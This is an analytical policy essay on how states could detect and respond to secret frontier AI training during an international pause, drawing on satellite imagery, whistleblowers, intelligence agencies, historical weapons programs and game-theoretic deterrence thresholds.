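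An existing data center gives no such warning. The state can begin training at any time, and monitors have at most the 145 days of the run to notice. Little changes on the outside during that time. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff are present, and pictures cannot show how fast the fans are turning, let alone what the chips are computing. Converting an existing building gives some warning, since the state still has to bring in power and cooling, but less than new construction, which has conspicuous early stages.

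Heat may eventually indicate that a finished site is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a busy data center may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night, and they think infrared satellites could be ready to monitor this within a year. SatVu, a commercial operator, launched an infrared satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters. But analysts cannot tell from a warm roof whether a data center is used for AI, or whether it is running training or inference. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the method for future research.

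Satellite companies also keep old images, which the Federation of American Scientists notes are easier to obtain than new ones. A government that becomes suspicious of a building can use them to check when its rival built it and whether the foundations suited a data center. The rival may have been training for months by then, but the images could shorten the argument about what the building is.

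## What intelligence agencies and insiders can find, and how late

The people who run the computers inside a converted factory know what those computers are doing, which a satellite image cannot show. Secret training also requires people to order and pay for the chips, and a team of engineers to leave other work to train the model. A rival can look for all these people, their messages and their payments whether the building draws ten megawatts or one.

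### What people, money and messages can reveal

Smaller projects are still harder to find this way because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. However, a project with 1,000 chips uses a hundredth of the electricity of one with 100,000 but probably needs far more than a hundredth of the engineers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built the data centers, supplied the parts and kept the machines running.

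The table draws mainly on *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

| Source | What it could show | Precedent | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | That a forbidden project exists, where it is and who runs it | Reward schemes for reporting financial fraud | Keep the team small and closely watched |
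| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not match | Inspectors' right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Rehearse the answers |
| Financial records | Chip purchases, rented computing, hiring | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | Use shell companies |
| Customs data | Chips arriving where declared sites do not need them | American checks on exported weapons | Use domestic or older chips |
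| Intercepted messages and hacking | Plans, code and perhaps the training run itself | Arms-control treaties that bar interference with each side's own monitoring | Keep the project off outside networks |

Researchers' movements may give the earliest clue. Few people can advance frontier AI, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. If 30 of them leave their companies in the same spring and stop publishing and attending conferences, an intelligence agency can investigate where they went. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. This kind of clue is weaker for AI, because companies already keep much of their best research to themselves and people change jobs often.

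Public records reveal a surprising amount, even about armed forces. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, found the Chinese military's published requests for suppliers "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from thousands of such documents that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) similarly examines contracts at Chinese universities, including a university that has supplied a state-owned shipbuilder. But the military publishes these requests because it wants to buy from commercial firms that don't normally work for it. A project that had to stay hidden from inspectors would use suppliers it already trusts.

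Intercepted communications and hacking could supply the most direct evidence. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the largest state hacking organizations have more than 1,000 people, including saboteurs and recruiters of human sources. An operation able to steal a model's weights could also read the training logs, which would show what the chips were doing. A government running a secret project would therefore isolate the project's computers, but isolation makes it harder to split training between sites, which is otherwise a good way to hide it.

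Nobody outside the agencies can say how well they already do this for AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* assumes that Washington has watched Chinese AI since about 2015 and that Beijing watches American developers too. Outsiders draw opposite conclusions from public information. In May 2025 Mike Kuiken, a member of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress.

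An international inspectorate would probably depend on these national agencies to learn of violations, as the IAEA often has. That makes findings harder to share, since an agency may not want to reveal how it made them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protection, but only two include financial intelligence, two include hacking or intercepts, and two include monitoring researchers' jobs.

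### How whistleblower schemes would work

American securities law is the usual model for whistleblower programs. Someone who reports a fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalty, may stay anonymous and has legal protection against retaliation. The scheme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

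A treaty would have to change the whistleblower model in several ways. A government caught cheating pays no fine that could fund a reward, so the money would have to come from a fund set up in advance. The employer is also the state, which can imprison whistleblowers and their relatives, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whole family. A determined state could also stop its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, which gives everyone the same chance to speak and makes it less obvious who did.

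The inspectors' reaction can also give a whistleblower away, for example if they arrive at a site the day after a report. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) sets out to protect each report while letting auditors use the reports to decide where to look. Any such scheme has a drawback. If some inspections have to happen without a report, so that no inspection proves there was one, inspectors will spend part of their time on sites that nobody suspects.

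The best data on timing come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers, mostly American, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. At least 27 of the 30 worked for the organization they reported, and at least 26 seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Employers retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four received death threats.

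At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick by the standards of fraud, but the entire response window in Gan's main example is one year. Half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organization, which would not alert a foreign government. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven.

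Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample includes only famous cases in which someone succeeded in exposing wrongdoing. It cannot show how many employees saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing, which is the number a treaty inspectorate would most want to know.

### The record of secret weapons programs

The closest evidence about secret state programs comes from nuclear and biological weapons. The years below come from IAEA reports on Iraq, Iran and Libya, the US intelligence briefing of April 2008 on Syria's reactor, Siegfried Hecker's report on his 2010 visit to North Korea, Britain's Butler Review (2004), and Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Some starting dates are approximate.

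| Program | Secret work began | Outsiders identified it | Delay | How they learned | Before it was usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A senior scientist defected to Britain | No |
| Iraq's enrichment of uranium with magnets | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspections after the Gulf War | Yes, because of the war |
| Iran's centrifuge program, including Natanz | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An exile group named the site in public; agencies may have known earlier | Yes |
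| Libya's renewed nuclear program | 1995 | 2000 | 5 years | Agencies penetrated the network of its supplier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan | Yes |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building | Yes, shortly before |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 at the latest | 3 years or less | Western intelligence agencies | Yes |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | 19 months | The government showed it to Hecker | No, according to his hosts |

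The median delay is six years. Outsiders identified five of the seven before they were usable, although inspectors got into Iraq only after it lost a war. The US Air Force's own survey of that war found that the target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began, while inspectors later uncovered more than 20.

Human sources were decisive in most of these cases. American analysts had found Syria's reactor building in satellite images, but they could not tell what it was until they obtained pictures of the inside. North Korea built an enrichment plant in a complex that foreign analysts had been photographing from space for decades. American officials did not find it, even though they had accused Pyongyang in 2002 of running a secret enrichment program and knew roughly what to look for.

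The most famous false alarm also depended heavily on human sources. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no nuclear program after 1991. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented the mobile biological laboratories he described. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had missed so much in 1991 that they were ready to treat Iraq's obstruction as proof. A false alarm of this size harms the accused and makes it harder to act on the next warning.

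Montgomery and Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) compared a larger set of American estimates of foreign nuclear programs with what later came to light, and found overestimates more often than underestimates. Some underestimates were serious, though. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Under mutual restraint, the tendency to overestimate means a government may often believe its rival is cheating when it is not, which is the problem of false findings in Avenhaus's threshold formula.

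### Programs that nobody found

The table leaves out every program that stayed secret. This makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose secret programs last ten years and outsiders have the same chance p of discovering each one in any year:

```
share discovered within n years         1 − (1 − p)^n
average delay of those discovered       1/p − n(1 − p)^n / [1 − (1 − p)^n]
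```

| Chance of discovery each year | Programs discovered within ten years | Average delay of the discovered ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 65% | 4.6 years |
| 5% | 40% | 5.1 years |
| 2% | 18% | 5.3 years |

The average delay hardly changes between the last three rows, while the share of programs discovered falls from two thirds to under a fifth. A list of known cases with delays of about five years is therefore very weak evidence of how many others escaped detection. Probably few finished nuclear programs remain hidden, because successful ones usually end in a test or a visible arsenal. Biological programs and secret AI projects need no such test, and the owner of a secret AI model could quietly use it to speed up its own research.

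A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the usual lists leave out some programs that agencies found early and governments then gave up under pressure. For example, Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA while Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons program. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington soon forced Taiwan to shut the program down.

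Undetected weapons programs cannot be counted, so modelers have to assume how often secret programs start. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting one, and justifies this partly on the grounds that it reproduces IAEA assessments of a detection probability of about 90%. The historical record does not confirm or refute the 90% figure.

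### Years of delay against months of breakout

The delays in the table are far too long for AI. If findings about a secret AI effort arrived at a steady rate with a median wait of six years, the rate would be 0.0096 a month. The chance of a finding within Gan's 12-month window would then be 11%, about a third of the 32% that his example requires. For an effort begun in month 24 of a pause, when the window is under six months, the chance would be 5%.

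That calculation assumes that clues accumulate with time, but they may accumulate with the amount of work done. Iran's centrifuge program spent most of its 17 years on small experiments, and an exile group exposed Natanz within about two years of the start of construction there. An AI project that fit its purchases, hiring and training into 12 months would also make its mistakes in that time. If agencies typically find a program at some stage of its progress instead of some number of years after it begins, the better guide is the five out of seven programs that they identified in time, and the prospects for catching a secret AI project look much less hopeless. Excluding Iraq, whose program was discovered because of the war, leaves four out of six.

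The Manhattan Project supports this reading. Soviet spies reported on it from early in its roughly three-year span and gave Moscow details of the plutonium bomb before the first test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that most of the spies acted out of ideology, and that counterintelligence suffered because it was split between several agencies and because the project was too rushed to be selective in hiring. A crash AI program would face the same pressure to hire people it had not fully vetted.

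Iraq is a counterexample. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to build a bomb within months from reactor fuel that the IAEA was already inspecting. The war interrupted the work. The inspectors did not learn of the plan until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, even though they had spent four years searching Iraq with far greater powers than any AI inspectorate is likely to get. A small group had diverted material from a declared site, and a government might misuse a declared data center in the same way.

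Neither case shows whether a faster program would be detected in time. The Manhattan Project was both careless and large, and the evidence does show that a fast program must be at least one of these to be caught in time.

### Whether insiders would expose an AI project

MIRI argues that secret AI projects would be hard to hide, partly because progress depends heavily on a small number of researchers. It guesses that if the 500 best researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their present speed. Inspectors could then focus on checking that those 500 people were not doing forbidden work, relying largely on whistleblowers, interviews and auditors placed inside the former AI companies. MIRI expects that governments that feared extinction would tighten the checks until they were satisfied. Scher and Thiergart likewise call whistleblower programs and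 interviews "likely to be effective".

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that a company could automate AI research in secret. These include that leaks become more likely as more people know and as the development grows in importance, and that foreign agencies would probably find out. AI engineers mostly work for commercial companies, know one another and have spent their careers outside the kind of closed institutes that built Soviet weapons. Chip sales also leave records.

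The obvious reply is that a state would choose a small group it trusts. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers unclear for this reason, since it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. How much it depends on them can be worked out from the finding rate. If n people know enough to expose a project, and each has the same small chance of doing so in a given year, the required chance per person is the yearly finding rate divided by n. For a 12-month window and no other source of findings:

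| People who know | Yearly chance per person for a 32% detection probability | For a 90% detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (all listed contributors to Gemini) | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 287 (all listed contributors to GPT-4) | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 0.45% | 2.7% |
| 20 (a small, hand-picked team) | 1.9% | 11.5% |

With 287 people, each would need about a one in 750 chance of talking each year for insiders alone to deter cheating in Gan's example. Several million Americans hold security clearances, and prosecutors charge only a handful of them with espionage in a typical year, or roughly one in a million. Counting uncaught spies would raise that rate, and foreign agencies would concentrate on the AI project, but one in a million is still far below one in 750. MIRI's case is stronger under a treaty, if every engineer is told that such work is a crime against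 everyone and has a safe way out, than for an ordinary state secret that staff believe protects their country.

A commenter on MIRI's post also objected that a surprising number of researchers would be ready to work for whoever defied a ban, even a drug cartel. MIRI replied that the know-how is rare, and that social pressure and government efforts would hold most people back, as they do with terrorist recruitment. That is a fair answer about cartels but a weaker one about governments, which can offer researchers legality, money and a patriotic reason. Scher guesses that criminal penalties might cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, but a state does not prosecute researchers for work it has told them to do.

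The figure of 500 is also less reassuring than it looks, because MIRI itself guesses that everyone else together would still improve algorithms at a third of today's speed. A hidden team would have only a few of those people, but it could read what the others published unless the research ban held everywhere.

AI is harder to expose than nuclear weapons in other respects. Scher, whose institute makes the optimistic case, concedes that AI research appears more difficult to detect than past weapons programs were, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Secret AI work is also the same as legal work. A technician who replaces cables in a hidden data center may honestly think it serves customers, so not everyone on the payroll could give evidence. AI also leaves no physical residue like uranium dust. IAEA inspectors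 found traces of enriched uranium in Iran, and of processed natural uranium at the bombed Syrian site, long after the activity that left them. A government can wipe a training run from its disks in an afternoon, leaving only witness accounts that it can deny.

Inspectors could demand interviews and searches to back up a witness, and there is a precedent for both. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Reliable lie detectors would also help, but the US National Research Council found in 2003 that polygraphs were not reliable enough for screening staff, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing something better because governments would abuse it.

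Automation may weaken the whole approach, perhaps before any agreement exists. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by then, possibly all of it, which would leave fewer people who might defect, gossip or disappear from conferences. Recruiting the few people left in the project would then matter more. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI makes human sources more important but also gives counterintelligence new ways to catch them. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse forbidden research and report it, though they add that a government could remove this behavior. A cheating government would still need people to do that, build the site and repair the machines. But a project that needed 287 informed people in 2023 might need 20 a few years from now, and each of them would have to be about fourteen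 times as likely to talk for the chance of detection to stay the same.

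## From a suspicious sign to an effective response

A tip from a technician won't deter cheating if the government that receives it does nothing. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem during the test-ban talks. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection may not stop a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A year later, in the Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?", he wrote that even if detection is very likely, a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

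A government that finds a suspicious sign has to believe it, usually has to persuade others, and then has to accept the burdens of responding. The time it spends making up its own mind adds to the detection delay, and any time after that counts as response time.

### The price of punishing a cheat

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured state might let them lapse to protect policies it cared about more. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) summarizes his view that the injured state could respond militarily by restoring the balance that would have existed without the treaty. A violator might not fear that much. Iklé described its attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it gains if nobody catches it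 and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the treaty.

In Gan's worked example, restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0, so a cheater that merely ends up back in a race loses 1.5. If restraint were worth only 1.2, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to 91%. The threat of returning to a race therefore deters a government that values the agreement, but does little to deter one that signed it reluctantly.

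Iklé's alternative was to leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. If a discovered cheater ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, the threshold would fall from 32% to 22%. But the punishing state would have to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defense and risking fiercer military competition. The lower threshold applies only if a rival believes the state will do this.

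### How much one sign proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. It has a monitoring method that raises a flag within a year on 60% of cheaters, but also on 10% of states that comply. In 1,000 such cases, 100 rivals would be cheating and 900 complying:

```
one flag        60 cheaters and 90 compliers      60 / (60 + 90)  = 40%
two flags       36 cheaters and  9 compliers      36 / (36 + 9)   = 80%
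```

After one flag, the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. A flag from a second, independent method with the same error rates raises the chance of guilt to 80%. These figures depend heavily on what the government believed beforehand:

| Chance of cheating before any flag | After one flag | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 42% | 82% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 96% |
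| 30% | 72% | 94% | 99% |

Alarms are hardest to believe when everyone expects an agreement to work. False alarms would also be common. A single detection method would have a 65% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state at least once in ten years.

A second flag counts for much less if it is not independent of the first. For example, if a compliant state's new cryptocurrency mine triggered the first alarm, the mine is still there and might have an even chance of triggering the next one. Two flags would then imply only a 44% probability of secret training. Independence is also easy to misjudge. Chayes (2006) recalls that the American government labeled trucks in satellite images of Iraq as mobile weapons laboratories to persuade the UN Security Council. People who had already heard the informant Curveball's invented story could have mistaken the images for a second sign, although the trucks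 looked suspicious only because of his story.

### How sure a government needs to be

How much certainty a response requires depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the loss from acting against an innocent rival and G the gain from acting against a guilty one. Acting is the better choice when the chance of guilt is at least:

```
L / (L + G)
```

Gan assumes that every finding is true, so he doesn't need this step, but the numbers for a restart can be taken from his payoffs. A government that restarts its program by mistake starts a race and gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, so the loss L is 1.5. If the rival really is cheating, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the gain G is 0.4. With these values, the government should be at least 79% sure that the rival is cheating before it restarts. Two flags are only just enough to reach that threshold, and one falls far short.

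Milder steps need less certainty. If a temporary halt to chip sales did 0.1 of harm when the suspicion was wrong and 0.2 of good when it was right, the suspicion would need only a 33% chance of being right, so one flag would justify the halt. Governments therefore have good reason to prepare small, reversible responses that they can take while still unsure.

### What waiting costs, and how inspections help

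If flags arrive at a steady rate, a method that catches 60% of cheaters in a year takes 13 months on average to flag a cheater. A government that has a flag from one method and waits for one from the other would therefore wait another 13 months on average, which is longer than Gan's 12-month window.

The alternative is to request an inspection. Suppose that an inspection takes a month from request to result, detects three out of four cheaters, and never produces a false accusation. The table shows the chance of a believed finding within the response window under each policy, for two independent methods.

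| Response window | At least one method flags | Government waits for both flags | Government inspects after the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 36% | 61% |
| 9 months | 75% | 25% | 53% |
| 6 months | 60% | 14% | 40% |
| 3 months | 37% | 4% | 20% |

The sensors are the same in every column. A government that requires two flags meets the 32% threshold only while the window is longer than about 11 months. In Gan's example, that is the case for roughly the first four months of a pause. A government that can inspect still meets the threshold in month 24, when the window has shrunk to 5.7 months.

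Inspections also clear innocent states sooner. If inspectors find nothing, the chance of guilt drops from 40% to 14%, close to where it began, so suspicion does not linger for a year. Visits need not be frequent, because with these error rates a compliant state would be flagged about once every five years, though a real country would have many more buildings that could set off an alarm.

These benefits shrink if the warning sign doesn't reveal a location. Inspectors can visit the source of a suspicious heat signature, but a gap between chip sales and declared chips gives them no site to inspect.

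The accused government may also refuse an inspection. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt if innocent governments often refuse too, as they might to protect other secrets. Suppose that 80% of cheaters would turn inspectors away. If 20% of innocent states would as well, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 40% to 73%, which is still too low for a restart. If only 5% would, the chance rises to 91%. Negotiators can therefore make a refusal more informative by limiting what inspectors see, so that innocent states have little reason to object. Daley's scheme includes this kind of managed access, along with a rapid process for challenges. A yearly quota of inspections would also help, because a government that used its full quota every year would not be making an accusation each time. This may keep the right to challenge inspections from going unused, as it always has under the Chemical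 Weapons Convention.

### How long governments have taken to respond

Past violations suggest that response time can be far longer than detection delay. National Institute for Public Policy (2018) examined a set of undisputed treaty violations, all of which lasted years. In one case, American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty limiting missile defenses. In the early 1980s, Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the American debate about Soviet violations was full of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia".

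The INF Treaty ended in much the same way. The United States declared Russia in violation in its annual reports of 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017, according to Russia Matters, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. Iklé predicted this reluctance from a state with other interests to protect. Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued for patience, warning that leaving in haste would damage the security of America and its allies, and proposed better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to deny Russia any benefit. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* argued instead that delay undermines the credibility of arms control. It also pointed out that Washington had no channel under the treaty for sharing specific evidence, so it could only assert that a violation had happened.

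Iklé thought the public had to see the evidence as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts doubts that it still sees American evidence that way. He notes that the Reagan administration failed to convince many friendly governments that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons in Asia, and that critics did not believe a bombed Sudanese pharmaceutical plant had been making weapons. He adds that some governments dispute the evidence because disputing it is easier than joining in the punishment. Countries that a violation does not threaten also have little reason to help. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

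Governments would probably move faster against a secret AI effort than they did against a cruise missile, since the stakes are higher and a restart needs no new weapon. They could save more time by agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, as Daley proposes. He suggests graduated steps, such as making inspections stricter or suspending access to each other's markets.

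### What each response asks of detection

No government has yet answered a secret AI effort, so the last column below is a judgment based on the earlier examples.

| Response | What the finding must show | Who must be convinced | Warning time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart by a clear leader | That the rival is cheating somewhere | The government itself | One or two months |
| Restart by a near-equal | The same | The government itself | One or two months, but the cheater keeps its head start |
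| Chip cut-off | Who supplies the project | The countries that make chips | Time to agree, plus at least five months if the training run takes 145 days |
| Broad sanctions | That the breach is serious | Many governments | Probably years |
| Sabotage or attack | Where the project is and how far it has got | The country's own leaders, then the rest of the world | Perhaps days or weeks if prepared, but before anyone copies the model |

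The time needed for an inspection comes on top, unless the finding was already convincing.

### Restarting one's own program

Restarting needs less outside help than any other response, and it is quick if companies have kept their chips running and their teams together. In Gan's main example, a leader that restarts while it is still ahead can keep its lead by putting as little as 0.86% of its computing power into research, because the follower does so little research. Between equals, a restart would not close the gap. If the cheater is found after five months and the restart takes another month, the cheater stays six months ahead, which is already a decisive lead in one of Gan's variants.

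A threat to restart deters only if the injured country would really prefer a race to waiting. Gan's condition, in the notation of his payoffs, is:

```
(1 − p2) × χ × Z   >   (c − d)  +  (p2 − p1) × Y
```

The left side is the share of strategic control that the country wins back, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race. On the right are the extra cost of development and the extra risk to everything else the country values. In the worked example this gives:

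```
0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2      against      0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8
```

The threat is credible, and the difference of 0.4 is the G used above. As a race gets more dangerous, G shrinks and the government must be more certain of cheating before it acts. If a race carried a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, and a lone effort still carried 20%, the government would have to be 95% sure that its rival was cheating, which would take three independent flags. If the risk from a race were above 53%, waiting would be better even if the cheating were proven.

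The 80% race risk from Gan's simulation is far past that point. The left side of the condition falls to 0.4, while the extra development cost alone is 0.6, so the threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes it credible by reducing the danger of the leader's own models. After six months of research, that danger is about two fifths lower at every later level of capability, and the threat becomes credible in month 6.1.

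An early discovery might still be useful. A government that found cheating in month three could keep quiet, continue its safety research for three more months and then restart, still ahead of a follower that needs a year to catch up. Gan's game leaves out this option because the injured country decides only once. Waiting would use up another three months of warning time, and it works only if the government can tolerate a proven violation for that long without the agreement collapsing.

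Fear of AI thus makes cheating less attractive, which lowers the detection threshold, but it also makes the usual punishment, a threat to race, less believable. Governments that considered a race close to suicidal would need a different response.

### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Cutting off chips punishes a cheater without adding to the danger from AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain for advanced AI chips is so fragile that a powerful country could hold up production for months or even years. The threat is believable because Washington already restricts chip sales to China, and the cost to the United States has been bearable.

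A cut-off works slowly, though, because it does nothing to chips that are already installed. It can stop an effort only if it begins before the last shipments arrive. In the earlier example of a site built over 24 months, that means acting while the building is still under construction. If a project uses hidden or diverted chips, a cut-off can at most prevent the next project.

A penalty also can't deter if it is already in force. If American controls stayed as tight as they were in November 2026, Washington would have few chip sales left to withdraw. An agreement that relaxed the controls would give it something to take away, but would also let China buy chips it might later misuse. Beijing could not use the same penalty, since it cannot cut American companies off from chips made in Taiwan, so it would need another way to punish an American breakout.

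Sanctions sometimes work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said they were instrumental in bringing its leaders to a deal, according to Roberts. But sanctions usually depend on other countries' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie don't address this when they assume that states can deter any detectable attack on their chip-monitoring system by retaliating in some way. The tamper-resistant chips they propose could allow a faster response if each chip needed a regularly renewed license to operate, because the inspectorate could then refuse to renew it. But this would affect only licensed chips, and a rival could abuse the power to switch them off.

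### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and, in the extreme case, attacking data centers. They believe the major powers are already in this position, even without an agreement.

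MAIM requires more detailed detection than a restart does, because a government must know where its rival is cheating to choose a target. It also needs to know how close the project is to success, since an attack on an ordinary data center would be an unprovoked act of war. If a mistaken attack gave the attacker a payoff of 0 in Gan's example and a justified one gave it 1.0, the attacker would need to be 86% sure that the attack was justified.

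Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that governments could observe each other well enough. Counting chips and data centers would have missed the algorithmic improvements behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might also mistake a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence. Arnold worries more about a government that sees an ambiguous sign and believes its rival is close to superintelligence. It can wait for better information and risk losing everything, or attack and risk starting an unnecessary war. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to strike first.

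Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, frightened states would still attack each other's projects, with less warning and no agreed limits. They recommend a series of escalating steps and regular talks about what would trigger each one. This fits the arithmetic above, because mild steps make sense on weaker evidence. The recommendation is less convincing for the most severe steps, where a mistake would do the most harm.

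Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival sabotages. In the threshold formula, the payoff for getting caught would then equal the payoff for complying, and only certain detection would deter. Iklé likewise doubted that merely restoring the balance would deter violations. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would also have to pay for hardening its data centers and would face growing pressure. If these burdens left a sabotaged state 0.5 worse off than one that had complied, the detection threshold in Gan's example would be 58%, well above the 32% for a restart.

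Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how much time there would be to respond. They want states to treat fully automated AI research as the activity that justifies sabotage. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's authors, objects that such research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Peter Wildeford is skeptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are only months apart.

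If the process takes a year, a government can inspect after the first flag and still have time to act. If it takes three weeks, a month-long inspection would finish too late, and the government would have to choose between not attacking and attacking at 40% certainty, which would be wrong six times in ten. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could then draw the line earlier, at activities that leave a wider margin. To enforce an earlier line, each side would need to see, well before any emergency, what the other's companies are doing, and neither government has yet agreed to allow that.

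## Estimated detection set against the requirement

The finding rate measures both how much detection an agreement requires and how much spies, satellites and inspectors can provide. Only findings that are believed count towards it, so an ambiguous satellite picture doesn't count until an inspection or a second source confirms it.

### The rate each standard demands

The average wait for a finding is one divided by the finding rate. Gan publishes the response windows in the table below, the two deterrence rates marked with an asterisk, and the 31-month figure. The other figures are calculated from his formulas.

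| Response window in Gan's model | Deterrence: findings a month | Deterrence: average wait | 10% standard: findings a month | 10% standard: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (main example, day one) | 0.032* | 31 months | 0.192 | 5.2 months |
| 5.74 months (main example, month 24) | 0.067* | 15 months | 0.40 | 2.5 months |
| 4.4 months (equal computing power, day one) | 0.087 | 11.5 months | 0.52 | 1.9 months |
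| 1.22 months (equal computing power, month 24) | 0.31 | 3.2 months | 1.9 | 16 days |

With Gan's payoffs, monitoring still deters secret training if the average wait before detection is up to 2.6 times as long as the window. Holding a secret effort's chance of success to 10% requires an average wait of no more than 43% of the window.

These are the longest waits that could be enough for deterrence. Gan notes that if governments discount the future, or if a catastrophe could strike before the effort ends, late detection hurts the cheater less and deterrence requires more monitoring. The windows also assume an immediate response. If confirming a finding and restarting together took two months, the 4.4-month window would shrink to 2.4 months, and the 10% standard would require an average wait of about one month (own calculation).

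### What monitoring supplies on the same scale

Nobody has published a detection rate for secret AI projects. The rates below are calculated from evidence about individual detection methods, and two rows also require an assumption.

| Source of findings | Findings a month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, if they do as well as against known secret weapons programs (median delay of six years) | 0.0096 | Almost 9 years |
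| 287 people who know, if each has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of exposing the project | 0.024 | 3.5 years |
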